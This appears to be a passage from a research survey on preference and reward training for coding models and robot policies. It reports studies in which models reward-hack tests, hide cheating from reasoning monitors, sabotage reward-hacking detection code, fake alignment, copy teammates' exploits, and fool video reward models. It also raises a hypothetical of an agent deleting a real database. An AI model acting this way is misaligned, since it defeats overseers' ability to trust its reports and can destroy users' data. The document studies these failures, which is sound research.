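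Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of tasks that the model passed while triggering the monitor fell from 28.57% without monitored training to 0.56% with it. The share it passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate, which is the sum of the two, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model that cheated more. Late in the unmonitored run, clean performance dropped sharply even though the pass rate stayed high.

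But the monitor was also used to determine which solutions counted as clean. If the model had learned a shortcut that wasn't on the list, its solutions would still have looked clean. Earlier experiments by Baker and colleagues give some reason to worry about this. As *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes them, penalizing a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its reasoning taught it to keep cheating and stop mentioning it. A check by people, or by a monitor not used in training, would make the Qwen result much more convincing.

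### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

A model rewarded for cheating on tests might learn only a few tricks for passing them, or it might become more willing to break rules in general. The first strong evidence for the worse possibility came from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time. Because it had learned by imitating examples rather than by earning rewards, the experiment did not show whether learning to exploit tests would have the same effect.

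In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on coding environments from the company's own training that they knew to be vulnerable. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be aligned. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent. The study shows that this can happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in ordinary training, because the researchers supplied the exploits and picked vulnerable environments.

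A later experiment found much less spread. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), the researchers first trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution, whose rules included honesty and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The model still learned to cheat on ImpossibleBench, even when they kept rewarding it for following the constitution in conversation. But on simple written tasks, such as a thank-you note graded by counting words like "grateful", it cheated about half as often as the original model.

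Severe misbehavior outside coding stayed near zero, but it did so in gpt-oss-20b without the constitution too, so character training doesn't explain the low rate. In a separate test of agents, however, harmful actions became slightly more common. Monitors also caught fewer of the character-trained models' exploits on software projects, apparently because those models cheated on tasks where exploits were harder to spot. These results come from one fairly small model, with one run of character training for each version of the constitution, and they don't rule out wider effects in larger models.

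### What the training instructions permit

How far a bad coding habit spreads to other behavior seems to depend partly on what the model is told about it. When Betley and colleagues changed their examples so that the user requested insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code no longer caused broad misbehavior. Similarly, when MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior largely disappeared. This is probably because a model that has permission to cheat isn't learning to disobey.

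Hu and colleagues trained models with instructions that ranged from requesting test exploits to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating but didn't prevent it, and the models' reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. Hu and colleagues didn't measure misbehavior outside coding. If the permission results are right, though, a prohibition could increase such misbehavior when the tests remain easy to exploit, because rewarding an exploit would also reward breaking an explicit rule.

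Khursheed and colleagues cite Jose and Stastny (2026), who found that training models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent wider misbehavior once the models learned to cheat. Permission to cheat may have to be in the task instructions. It also doesn't make the code correct, so developers still have to repair the tests.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coding agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so an exploit can spread without further training. Hu and colleagues showed other agents programs from a model that had learned to cheat. After seeing three programs from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 used a known exploit in 51.5% of its own submissions, and after seeing ten, it did so in 84.9%. The rate was 15% to 17% for Claude Opus 5 and below 1% for GPT-5.5. A submission counted as an exploit only if it contained a known exploit,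 passed the vulnerable test runner and failed a stricter one.

Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using problems from ImpossibleBench in which one test was wrong. The instructions prohibited special treatment of test inputs and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced most of this increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated.

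Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the code in the record, 34% of the agents who saw the code still cheated, because it showed them a way to pass. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

These main figures come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The models' weights never changed, so the agents were responding to what they had just read. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem.

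Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Hu and colleagues had found nearly the reverse ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying exploits readily and GPT-5.5 almost never. The models and exploits differed between the studies, so neither shows that one company's models are generally better at resisting cheating.

Honest agents can slow the spread of cheating by warning their teammates early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the warning. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

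## What makes code good or harmful beyond passing tests?

Programmers want code that works, is easy to read and change, and follows their instructions. Unit tests cover little beyond whether it works. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-IF* that model rankings on Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between two code suggestions, correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular test-based benchmarks.

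Researchers suspected that coding benchmarks were missing instructions about how to write the code. They collected 30 instructions that software can check, such as keeping every line under 79 characters or allowing at most three branches in a function. They added five of these to each of 2,195 problems from two existing benchmarks, one of practical tasks and one of contest problems. The best models followed all five on only 47% of the practical tasks and 41% of the contest problems. The extra instructions didn't change what the programs had to do, but models solved about 6% fewer problems on average.

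Zhong and colleagues then compared 31 models' results with more than 800,000 votes on coding answers from LMArena, a public website where people choose between two anonymous models. They gave each model a combined score,

α × share of instructions followed + (1 − α) × share of problems solved,

and looked for the α that best predicted the model's rating. On practical tasks, the best value was 0.4 for predicting the ratings themselves and 0.7 for predicting their order. A mixture chosen this way can't do worse than either measure alone, because α can be 0 or 1, but here it did clearly better than both. For contest problems, correctness alone predicted the votes better than obedience alone. The comparison is between whole models, so some other quality that good models share could explain part of the correlation.

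### Judging a program by using it

Long programs are hard to compare by reading them. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built *BigCodeArena*, a website that runs programs from two models and lets people click through the results, or edit the code, before they vote. The site shows both results at the same time so people don't favor the faster model. In one session, a user tested an event planner by filling in its form, then called the page "very boring looking" and asked for more emojis and brighter colors. A unit test could check that the form saves an event, but it couldn't detect that the user finds the page boring.

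In the study, 13 of 15 AI judges agreed with people's choices more often when they received screenshots and other output along with the code. The judges had three possible answers (either program, or a tie), and the best judge's agreement rose from 59% to 66%. Two judges did worse, one of them falling from 57% to 47%. The study doesn't directly measure how much running the code changed people's own choices, because everyone whose vote counted had run it.

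The Qwen team had a similar problem when it trained models to build web pages. *The Verification Horizon* describes judges that scored pages from their code and screenshots, using a checklist of about 26 items per page. These judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons. The low agreement is more worrying because training depends on the scores of individual pages. Models trained on such static judges learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code.

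The team therefore built a judge that operates the page. One model plans a series of clicks, scrolls and form entries, a server carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores the recording and the code against the checklist. Padding the code no longer raised the score, and program length stayed stable. The team also used this judge to pick the best of four answers to each request and trained a model on the winners, which raised its score on an internal, human-graded benchmark from 78 to 84. The planning model chooses all its actions in advance, which saves computation but means it can't adapt if a click has an unexpected result.

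### Imitation or comparison?

Once developers know which programs people prefer, they can train a model to imitate the better ones, apply DPO to pairs of programs, or do both in turn. Yin, Ni and colleagues (*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, 2025) predicted that imitation would be enough when a check can show that an answer is as good as possible, and that DPO would help when a better answer may still exist.

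Their argument depends on where DPO moves probability. Suppose a model gives three programs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by changing the probabilities to 0.2, 0 and 0.8, which gives most of the probability to a program that nobody compared. If the first program was correct, the third can't be more correct and may be wrong, whereas if the first was preferred for its speed, the third might be faster still.

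Yin and colleagues tested six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and their results fit the prediction. Imitation alone did at least as well on correctness as imitation followed by DPO in all six models. Adding DPO changed the security results by less than one percentage point in either direction.

The evidence that DPO helps elsewhere is weaker, although the results for short code fit the prediction better. Adding DPO increased the share of problems solved with fast programs in four models, but by at most 0.4 percentage points, or two of the 500 test problems. It lowered the share solved with simple programs in five models. In five models, a larger proportion of the programs that passed their tests were fast, so DPO may have made programs faster but less often correct.

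### Learning from what users say next

Users rarely rate a coding assistant's work, but their next message often shows what they thought of it. The Qwen team collected about 125,000 records of senior engineers at its company working with an assistant. A language model labeled each of the engineers' replies as positive, neutral or negative ("No, revert it" is negative), and had to quote the words that justified the label. 20% of the replies were negative and only 3.5% were positive, since satisfied engineers usually moved on to the next request.

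This feedback doesn't come in pairs, so the team used a version of KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single outputs marked good or bad. They applied the loss separately to each of the assistant's responses and used ordinary imitation for those with neutral feedback. Compared with imitating all responses equally, this raised the model's score from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8% to 28.1% on a private benchmark. The engineers and the private benchmark come from the same company, which may be why the gain there was so large.

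Rejected work was still useful for training. When the team removed it from the imitation data, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. An engineer may reject a long response because of one mistake, even when the rest is good programming.

But users can report only the problems they notice. A program with a security flaw may do everything the user asked for until somebody attacks it.

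### Three kinds of harm

Code can cause harm in at least three ways:

- A well-meaning user may receive a program with a hidden vulnerability.
- A malicious user may receive a program that works exactly as requested, such as one that steals passwords.
- An agent may do damage while it works, for example by deleting files, even if the program it delivers is fine.

Most preference training for code security deals with vulnerable programs. For example, a shop's website might look up a customer by inserting whatever the visitor types into a database command. This code passes every test that uses ordinary names, but a visitor who types part of a command instead of a name may be able to make the database return every customer's record.

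### Making pairs of insecure and repaired code

Programmers usually fix security flaws before publishing their code, so public examples are scarce. An earlier project, SafeCoder, found only 465 usable examples in 145 million code changes. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead has the model produce vulnerable code and then repair it.

The method starts with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog of security flaws. For each flaw and programming language, a general language model generates situations where the flaw could occur and adds one to an ordinary programming task. For example, a request to print some text might become a request to show visitors' comments on a web page, where a careless program could let one visitor run code in another's browser. The new tasks led to about 25 times as much vulnerable code as ordinary ones.

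The model to be trained then writes several programs for each task. A *static analyzer*, which searches code for dangerous patterns without running it, flags the vulnerable ones. The same model receives each flagged program with a description of the flaw and tries to fix it. If the analyzer finds nothing wrong with the repaired version, the two versions form a preference pair, with the repaired one as the winner and the flagged one as the loser.

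Training only on these security pairs could teach the model to add security measures everywhere, even where they break the program. Xu and colleagues therefore add pairs for the original, ordinary tasks, in which the ordinary program is preferred to the repaired one. To choose the most useful of these added pairs, they first train on the security pairs alone and see which ordinary programs the model becomes less likely to write as the repaired ones become more likely.

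They train with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its loss is

−log σ( β [L(w) − L(l)] − γ ),

where L is the average log probability per token and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead.

The method cut the share of vulnerable programs from 51% to 33% for Phi-3-mini and from 52% to 26% for CodeLlama-7B. Training on SafeCoder's real examples reduced it only to 45% and 40%. Both models also became slightly better at ordinary programming, but in a smaller test with Phi-3-mini, this improvement depended on having enough ordinary pairs.

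| Share of ordinary pairs used | Vulnerable programs (%) | Ordinary tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40.8 | 42.8 |
| 10% | 5.9 | 15.3 |
| 30% | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| 70% | 25.6 | 45.1 |

With 10% of the ordinary pairs, the model looks by far the most secure, so a developer who measured only vulnerabilities would choose it. But it has lost nearly two thirds of its ability to solve ordinary tasks.

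### Training only on the tokens that differ

A secure program and an insecure one may differ in a single line. For example, the insecure version may contain a password, while the secure version reads it from a protected setting. The ordinary loss spreads its effect over the whole program, most of which has nothing to do with security. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) introduces localized preference optimization (LPO), which compares only the tokens that differ. Let C(w) be the sum of the log probabilities of those tokens in the secure version, divided by that version's total length, and let C(l) be the same for the insecure version. The loss is

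−log σ( β [C(w) − C(l)] − γ ) − α × log probability of the other tokens in w.

The second part is ordinary imitation, which keeps the rest of the program intact. The researchers had GPT-4o write about 10,000 pairs, with an explanation of each flaw and its repair. At first, 37% of the supposedly secure programs still had a security problem. Having GPT-4o revise them once using analyzers' reports reduced this to 13%. Two more rounds reduced it to 9% but made the code needlessly complicated, and models trained on it did worse.

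The table shows how each part of the method affected Starcoder2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Programs with a flagged flaw (%) | Ordinary tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 33.2 |
| Imitation only | 31.6 | 38.2 |
| Full LPO | 11.4 | 38.9 |
| LPO on all tokens | 32.0 | 38.3 |
| LPO without the imitation term | 8.0 | 27.4 |
| LPO without the explanations | 12.2 | 18.8 |

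Nearly all the improvement over imitation came from restricting the loss to the tokens that differ. Without the imitation term, analyzers flagged flaws in fewer programs, but the model solved far fewer tasks. This was a form of reward hacking, since analyzers can treat code as secure even when it is incoherent or can't be parsed.

Some models also solved fewer ordinary tasks after the full method than after imitation alone. Mistral-7B solved 37.1% after imitation but only 28.7% after LPO, close to its original 27.4%. In some programs, the trained models added unnecessary error handling or avoided a risky function that the task required.

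### What an analyzer misses

The LPO paper uses two analyzers, CodeQL and Bandit, both to improve the training examples and to grade the results. Its models may therefore have learned partly to avoid what these tools detect, which is not the same as writing secure code.

Analyzers are good at finding dangerous code, but many flaws come from missing code. *SPLASH* (2026) gives the example of a program that never checks whether a user has permission, which often leaves no pattern for an analyzer to match. If a website shows any invoice whose number appears in the address, without checking whether the invoice belongs to the user, every line of its code may still look normal.

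An analyzer can also get the overall rate of secure programs right while often being wrong about individual programs. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), people judged 61% of programs secure and the analyzer Semgrep classified 60% as secure, but the two verdicts matched on only 65% of the programs. If Semgrep's output had been used to label preference pairs, many of the labels would have been wrong.

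*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that static analyzers do worse on programs that work. In one comparison, fixing every weakness the analyzers flagged would have left more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. Where analyzers raised warnings often, they flagged 76% to 90% of all working programs, and a flagged program was hardly more likely to be insecure than any other.

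Security scores can be misleadingly high when they count programs that don't work. *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* (2026) examined three earlier training and prompting methods whose output CodeQL had rated 55%, 66% and 98.5% secure. When programs also had to work and pass every analyzer, the figures fell to 10%, 7% and 15.5%. The paper didn't examine ProSec or LPO, but their developers measured security and function on separate sets of tasks, so their results don't show how many programs were both secure and working.

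A more direct test is to attack the program. The benchmark BaxBench counts a working program as insecure if an attack on it succeeds. Such attacks can reveal a missing permission check that an analyzer would overlook. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, though a program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Developers who want to use these results for training need working attacks, and a model that can write them is also useful to criminals.

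### When the same code can attack or defend

A script could request invoice 1, invoice 2 and so on from the website with the missing check, and save whatever comes back. The site's developer could run it on a test server to prove that the flaw exists and later to confirm the repair, but a stranger could run the same script on the live site to steal customers' records. Any unit test would give the same results in both cases.

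A preference label for this script therefore depends on who asked for it and why. The model should give the developer a working script and refuse the thief, but if both send the same request, no number of preference pairs can teach it to tell them apart. Image editing has the same problem, because a photograph can't show whether its subject agreed to the edit.

A code assistant can explain the flaw and write a fix without writing the attack, or write a script that works only on the user's own computer. It can also ask what the script is for, though the user may lie. For a website, a service could ask the user to place a random string on the server to show that they control it.

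That check doesn't work for software that people install themselves. A researcher can legitimately test an attack on their own copy of a popular program, but the same attack will work on everyone else's copy until they update it. If a model refuses to help, it slows down the researcher who wants to report the flaw, and a criminal might still get the attack from another model, but if it helps everyone, criminals will have the attack before most users have installed a fix. The better policy depends on how much damage the attack could do and how quickly people can fix the flaw, neither of which is visible in the code.

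*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that someone could also misuse its insecure examples to train a model to write vulnerable code, then offer that model to unsuspecting programmers. They would only need to swap the winner and loser in each pair. Betley and colleagues' experiments suggest that training on insecure code might also make the model misbehave outside programming.

### Damage done along the way

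An agent can do harm even if the user is honest and the finished program is secure. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a test that fails because of an unexpected record in a database. The agent empties the database, and the test passes. This may be a sensible solution if the database held made-up test data, but if it held the company's real orders, the agent has destroyed them.

The usual reward for coding agents is the same in these cases because it depends only on whether the project passes its tests at the end. To penalize the damage, developers must judge the whole trajectory, including the commands the agent ran and what it knew when it ran them. They could build a preference pair that ranks an agent that checks which database it is using, or asks first, above one that deletes the records immediately. Both agents might pass the tests, so a rater who saw only the final code would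 have no reason to prefer either.

Developers can also limit what an agent can damage. Zhuo and colleagues ran every program on their website in a temporary, isolated environment because they couldn't rule out harmful code. Isolation works well for a demonstration, but an agent that maintains a company's systems needs access to some of them. Backups and narrow permissions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because an agent with permission to update orders can still update them wrongly.

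User feedback has a weakness here because it arrives after the agent has acted. "No, revert it" is a useful label when the engineer can undo the agent's bad edit, but reverting can't restore deleted records that nobody backed up or retrieve customer data that the agent has already sent to somebody else.

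## How are robot policies trained on preferences?

Robot policies can learn from comparisons between attempts at a task, much as chat models learn from comparisons between answers. Researchers trained simulated robots on human comparisons before they trained chat assistants that way. For real robots, developers now mostly use automatic scores, success labels and corrections instead, because real attempts are slow to collect and watch.

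### Comparisons before chat

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari game players without giving them a programmed reward. A person watched two clips of the policy's behavior, each lasting a second or two, and picked the better one. A reward model then learned to score every moment so that the clips' total scores predicted the choices:

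P(clip A beats clip B) = σ(total score of A − total score of B).

This is the Bradley-Terry model, with scores summed over time instead of a single score. The researchers trained the policy on the learned scores while the person kept judging new clips, so the reward model also learned about behavior the policy had just acquired. To save effort, they asked the person about pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. A good backflip is easy to recognize but hard to define with a formula, yet after about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips repeatedly.

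Letting a robot fail thousands of times is practical in simulation but difficult in the real world, where the robot can break things and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. Developers therefore start with a policy that already succeeds some of the time.

### Learning from demonstrations

That policy is usually a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers build it from a model already trained on images and text. Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA, divide movements into tokens and predict them one at a time. Others use diffusion or flow matching to produce a short series of movements at once.

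Most training is imitation. A person steers the robot through a task many times, and training raises

Σ log π(action | camera image, instruction),

summed over every step of these demonstrations. Nearly all of them end in success, so the policy gets few examples of a dropped cup or of how to recover from one. Its own small errors can also move the arm into positions that no demonstrator visited, where its next action is less reliable. Even without that effect, a 1% chance of a ruinous slip at each of 150 steps would leave only 22% of attempts intact. Demonstrators also differ in what they care about. One may work fast while another keeps well clear of obstacles, and imitation blends the two without any indication of which the user wants.

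### Whole attempts as preference pairs

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, applied DPO to entire trajectories, so that a VLA could learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones. The probability of a trajectory is a product over its steps, and part of each factor comes from physics, such as how a box slides when the gripper pushes it. Nobody can calculate that part, but it is the same for the policy and the reference model, so it cancels in their ratio. This leaves

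log[π(trajectory)/ref(trajectory)] = Σ log[π(action)/ref(action)],

which goes into the ordinary DPO loss. Small changes add up over a long attempt. If training makes each of 100 actions 1% more likely, the whole trajectory becomes 2.7 times as likely.

To decide which attempts are better, a vision-language model first splits the task into stages, such as grasping a box, carrying it and putting it down. Another vision model picks out important points in the scene, and a language model writes cost functions based on them, for instance a cost for bringing the gripper too close to an obstacle. Each cost applies only above a threshold. An attempt's score is then

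λ₁ × log π(trajectory) + λ₂ × exp(−total cost) + λ₃ × success,

where success is 1 or 0. The first term favors attempts that the policy was already likely to make. Zhang and colleagues describe the second as a product over stages, meant to reflect that an early mistake spoils what follows. But a product of exponentials equals the exponential of the sum, so by itself this term ranks attempts exactly as their total cost would.

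For each task, the method pairs each of the three highest-scoring attempts with each of the three lowest-scoring ones, giving nine pairs. It trains the policy on these pairs, collects new attempts from the improved policy and repeats. In simulation, training with the full score gave an average success rate of 43.1%. Pairing random successes with random failures gave 34.6%, so it helped to know how well each attempt went as well as whether it succeeded. Leaving the costs out of the score gave 36.8%.

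On 28 real-world tasks, Zhang and colleagues' policy succeeded 52.3% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for the same model trained only by imitation. On tasks like those in the training data, the success rates were 67.5% and 45%. Lowering the threshold for collision costs produced a more careful version, with a reported 44% reduction in the collision rate. In one test, an obstacle stood between a box and the pot it belonged in. The version trained for task success delivered the box but hit the obstacle, while the careful version went around it.

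No person states a preference in this pipeline. Language and vision models write the costs, the likelihood comes from the policy itself, and the success term depends only on the outcome. People exercise judgment when they choose the objective and tune the thresholds by hand, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge can introduce subjective bias. For example, setting a threshold of two centimeters from a wine glass instead of five is a decision about acceptable risk, made before the robot is deployed.

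### Actions that can't be undone

Developers can rarely compare a good and a bad robot action in exactly the same situation. Once a robot has knocked over a cup, it can't try a different grasp from the same position, and even two attempts that start alike soon diverge. A chat model can answer the same question twice, so raters can compare its answers fairly.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore trained without pairs in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*. A person watches the robot and takes over with a handheld controller when it is about to fail. The method marks the ten actions before the takeover as bad, and the robot's other actions and the person's corrections as good. Ten actions take half a second on their real robot. Training then uses a version of KTO.

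Their second problem concerns VLAs that output movements as tokens. Suppose the correct movement corresponds to token 100. Predicting token 101 moves the arm almost correctly and predicting token 200 could send it across the table, but an ordinary token loss treats both simply as the wrong token. Xia and colleagues convert the prediction back into a movement and measure its distance from the recorded one. Let w be that distance as a share of the total over the training batch. The weights are

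1 − exp(−β₁w) for a good action,

exp(−β₂w) for a bad action.

Training therefore concentrates on good actions that the policy still gets badly wrong and on bad actions that it still comes close to repeating.

On four simulated tasks, the starting policy succeeded 40.5% of the time and the full method 48%. GRAPE's trajectory loss reached 41.5%, KTO without the new weights about 44%, and DPO only 37%. The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage because its rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added, not real mistakes. The full method's advantage over plain KTO is small enough to be due to chance.

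The real-robot results are more convincing. The robot had to fit a square piece onto a stick, under normal conditions and with the stick's position, the stick's color or the tablecloth changed. Over the four conditions, the starting policy succeeded in 25 of 80 trials. After learning from 20 supervised runs, the full method succeeded in 45. Training with GRAPE's loss gave 36 successes, and further imitation that included the corrections gave 22, so it mattered that the full method also trained the policy away from the actions that had led to trouble.

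### Asking for better than expected

The company Physical Intelligence uses failures differently, keeping the bad actions in the training data and labeling them as bad. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes this method, called RECAP.

People first judge whether each attempt succeeded. From these labels, a second network learns to estimate a value V, which is minus the number of steps left until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The advantage of an action compares what happened next with what the network expected:

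advantage = reward over the next N steps + V(afterwards) − V(before),

where each step costs 1. Suppose the network expects a shirt to take another 100 steps. If ten steps later it expects 80, the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100 = 10, because the robot did twenty steps' worth of work in ten. If the robot has crumpled the shirt and now needs 130 steps, the advantage is −40.

The VLA then trains by imitation on all the data, with one extra line of text in its input that gives the advantage as positive or negative, depending on a threshold for the task. Human corrections always count as positive. When the robot works, its input always contains the positive label. By Bayes' rule, this selects actions according to

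π(action | better) = π(action) × P(better | action) / P(better).

An action that makes up 10% of the data in some situation rises to an 18% share if it is better than expected 90% of the time, compared with 50% for all actions in that situation. This method is practical because it doesn't require calculating the probability of a movement, which is difficult for flow-matching models like this one.

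Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on folding laundry, assembling cardboard boxes and making espresso with a commercial machine. Compared with the same model before it practiced on the task, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates were above 90% on every task except varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

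Corrections are not always necessary. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot practiced without them for two rounds of 300 attempts and completed 50% more items per hour. In a stricter test, where a shirt counted only if its collar faced up, two rounds of 600 attempts raised success to 97%. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful mainly for large mistakes, since even expert operators can't reliably show a robot how to be slightly faster. Even without corrections, people had to label the attempts and reset the scene, which takes a lot of work over hundreds of attempts per task.

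### Reward models that watch video

A model that scores robot videos could take over the labeling if it has learned to recognize failures, but public robot datasets contain mostly successes.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned videos of successful robot attempts into examples of failure by changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf" and none on cleaning the pot. They also cut videos short, so the robot appears to stop before finishing. A vision-language model rejected examples whose labels didn't fit. The researchers then added real successes and failures that people had scored, which brought the training set to about 45,000 examples. They trained two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to score an attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

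On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, the lowest error of 22 models. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69, while a Google model built for robotics was off by 0.91. Without the artificial failures, the smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45, although it did just as well on the subset with naturally occurring failures, all of which came from one type of robot.

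In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate progress at every frame instead of scoring only the whole attempt. They used over a million trajectories from people and 21 kinds of robots. For an expert demonstration, they set progress equal to the share of time elapsed, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 even if the demonstrator spent the first half hesitating. Elapsed time can't be used this way for failed attempts, because a robot may nearly finish and then drop what it is holding.

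For those, Liang and colleagues used comparisons. The model also receives two videos with one instruction and predicts which completes the task better. An expert's attempt is preferred over a failed one, a video of the requested task over one of a different task, and a normal video over one that runs partly backward, as if the robot were undoing its work. No annotator has to compare the videos. In the survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that comparisons still have to be converted into a usable reward. In Liang and colleagues' model, the progress estimates provide that reward, and learning to compare videos makes the estimates more accurate.

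The table shows two measures of that accuracy on robots and scenes collected separately for testing. The first is the correlation between the model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. The second is how well the final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, from −1 (fully reversed) to 1 (perfect).

| Training | Rising scores in successful videos | Correct order of attempts |
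|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Testing only on successful videos would show almost no difference between these models. But a robot in training fails often, and a reward that doesn't distinguish failure from success will train it badly. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the second measure. When Liang and colleagues trained their own model on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so their larger dataset seems to account for more of their lead than their method does.

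### The task, and the way the user wants it done

Success and speed cover much of what people want from a robot that assembles boxes. In a home, people also care how the robot does the job. Someone may want a mug handed over by its handle, placed on a coaster, or kept away from a laptop.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated benchmark for such requests. It distinguishes preferences about motion (avoid part of the table), about skill (turn the handle outward) and about the user's profile (this person protects table surfaces, so use a coaster). These preferences are instructions from the person the robot serves, whereas a preference pair usually records someone else's judgment. A policy can therefore fit many such pairs and still fail to follow its user's preferences, for example by putting a mug directly on the table.

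The benchmark measures how often the robot completes the task and, separately, how well it satisfies the preference, with no credit for a failed task. The table gives both scores in percent for the VLA π0.5, before and after training on demonstrations that followed preferences.

| Preference | Success before | Satisfaction before | Success after | Satisfaction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | 97.5 | 24.4 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
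| Skill | 100.0 | 25.0 | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| User profile | 19.1 | 19.1 | 86.7 | 85.2 |

The untrained policy probably did the task in its usual way and ignored the request, even where its satisfaction was 25%. Each attempt earns 0, 1/4, 3/4 or 1, and the motion and skill figures are exactly what the policy would get if every successful attempt earned 1/4. Training largely fixed this, although the robot then failed more often at the tasks with skill preferences.

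The policy didn't generalize well. Average satisfaction fell from 82% to 28% when the objects were in a new arrangement. It was 43% when the prompt only implied the preference, for instance by mentioning that a mug had just come out of the microwave. Mixing in ordinary demonstrations raised the 43% to 70% but made the policy worse at preferences about motion.

Recording new demonstrations for every preference and every task would take a lot of work. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reduces the labeling by training a model to recognize preferences in demonstrations of one set of tasks, then using it to label demonstrations of new tasks. In the paper's simulations, the resulting policies followed preferences 85% of the time, compared with 59% after ordinary fine-tuning, and completed about as many tasks. The new demonstrations must still contain the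 desired behavior.

Preferences can also conflict with the task, as when someone asks for a pan on the stove but wants the robot to stay away from the stove. In Li and colleagues' tests of such conflicts, the policy completed the task in 33% of attempts, followed the preference in 29% and did neither in 38%. The benchmark gives priority to the task and doesn't test whether the robot should ask first. Putting the task first could easily be wrong if the user mentioned the stove because it was hot.

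## What does a robot learn from a reward model that watches video?

A robot trained on video can learn to make its attempts look successful instead of learning the task. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early example, in which people compared short clips of simulated robots. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp on video. The raters couldn't judge depth well from the picture, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene as a guide.

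Vision-language models can make the same mistake when they replace the raters. In *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026), robots learned tasks from scratch with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the estimates, policies often earned high scores but almost never completed the task. The models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and the robots learned to produce such views. In a manual review, false successes like these accounted for 42% of the failures under GPT-5 and 38% under Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 9% under the researchers' own reward model.

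That model had trained on unsuccessful attempts as well as expert ones, and policies exploited it much more when the researchers left the real failures out of its training data. Most of the full version's failures came from scores that were too low or too noisy to learn from. Such scores waste training time, but they don't teach a robot to earn reward without completing the task.

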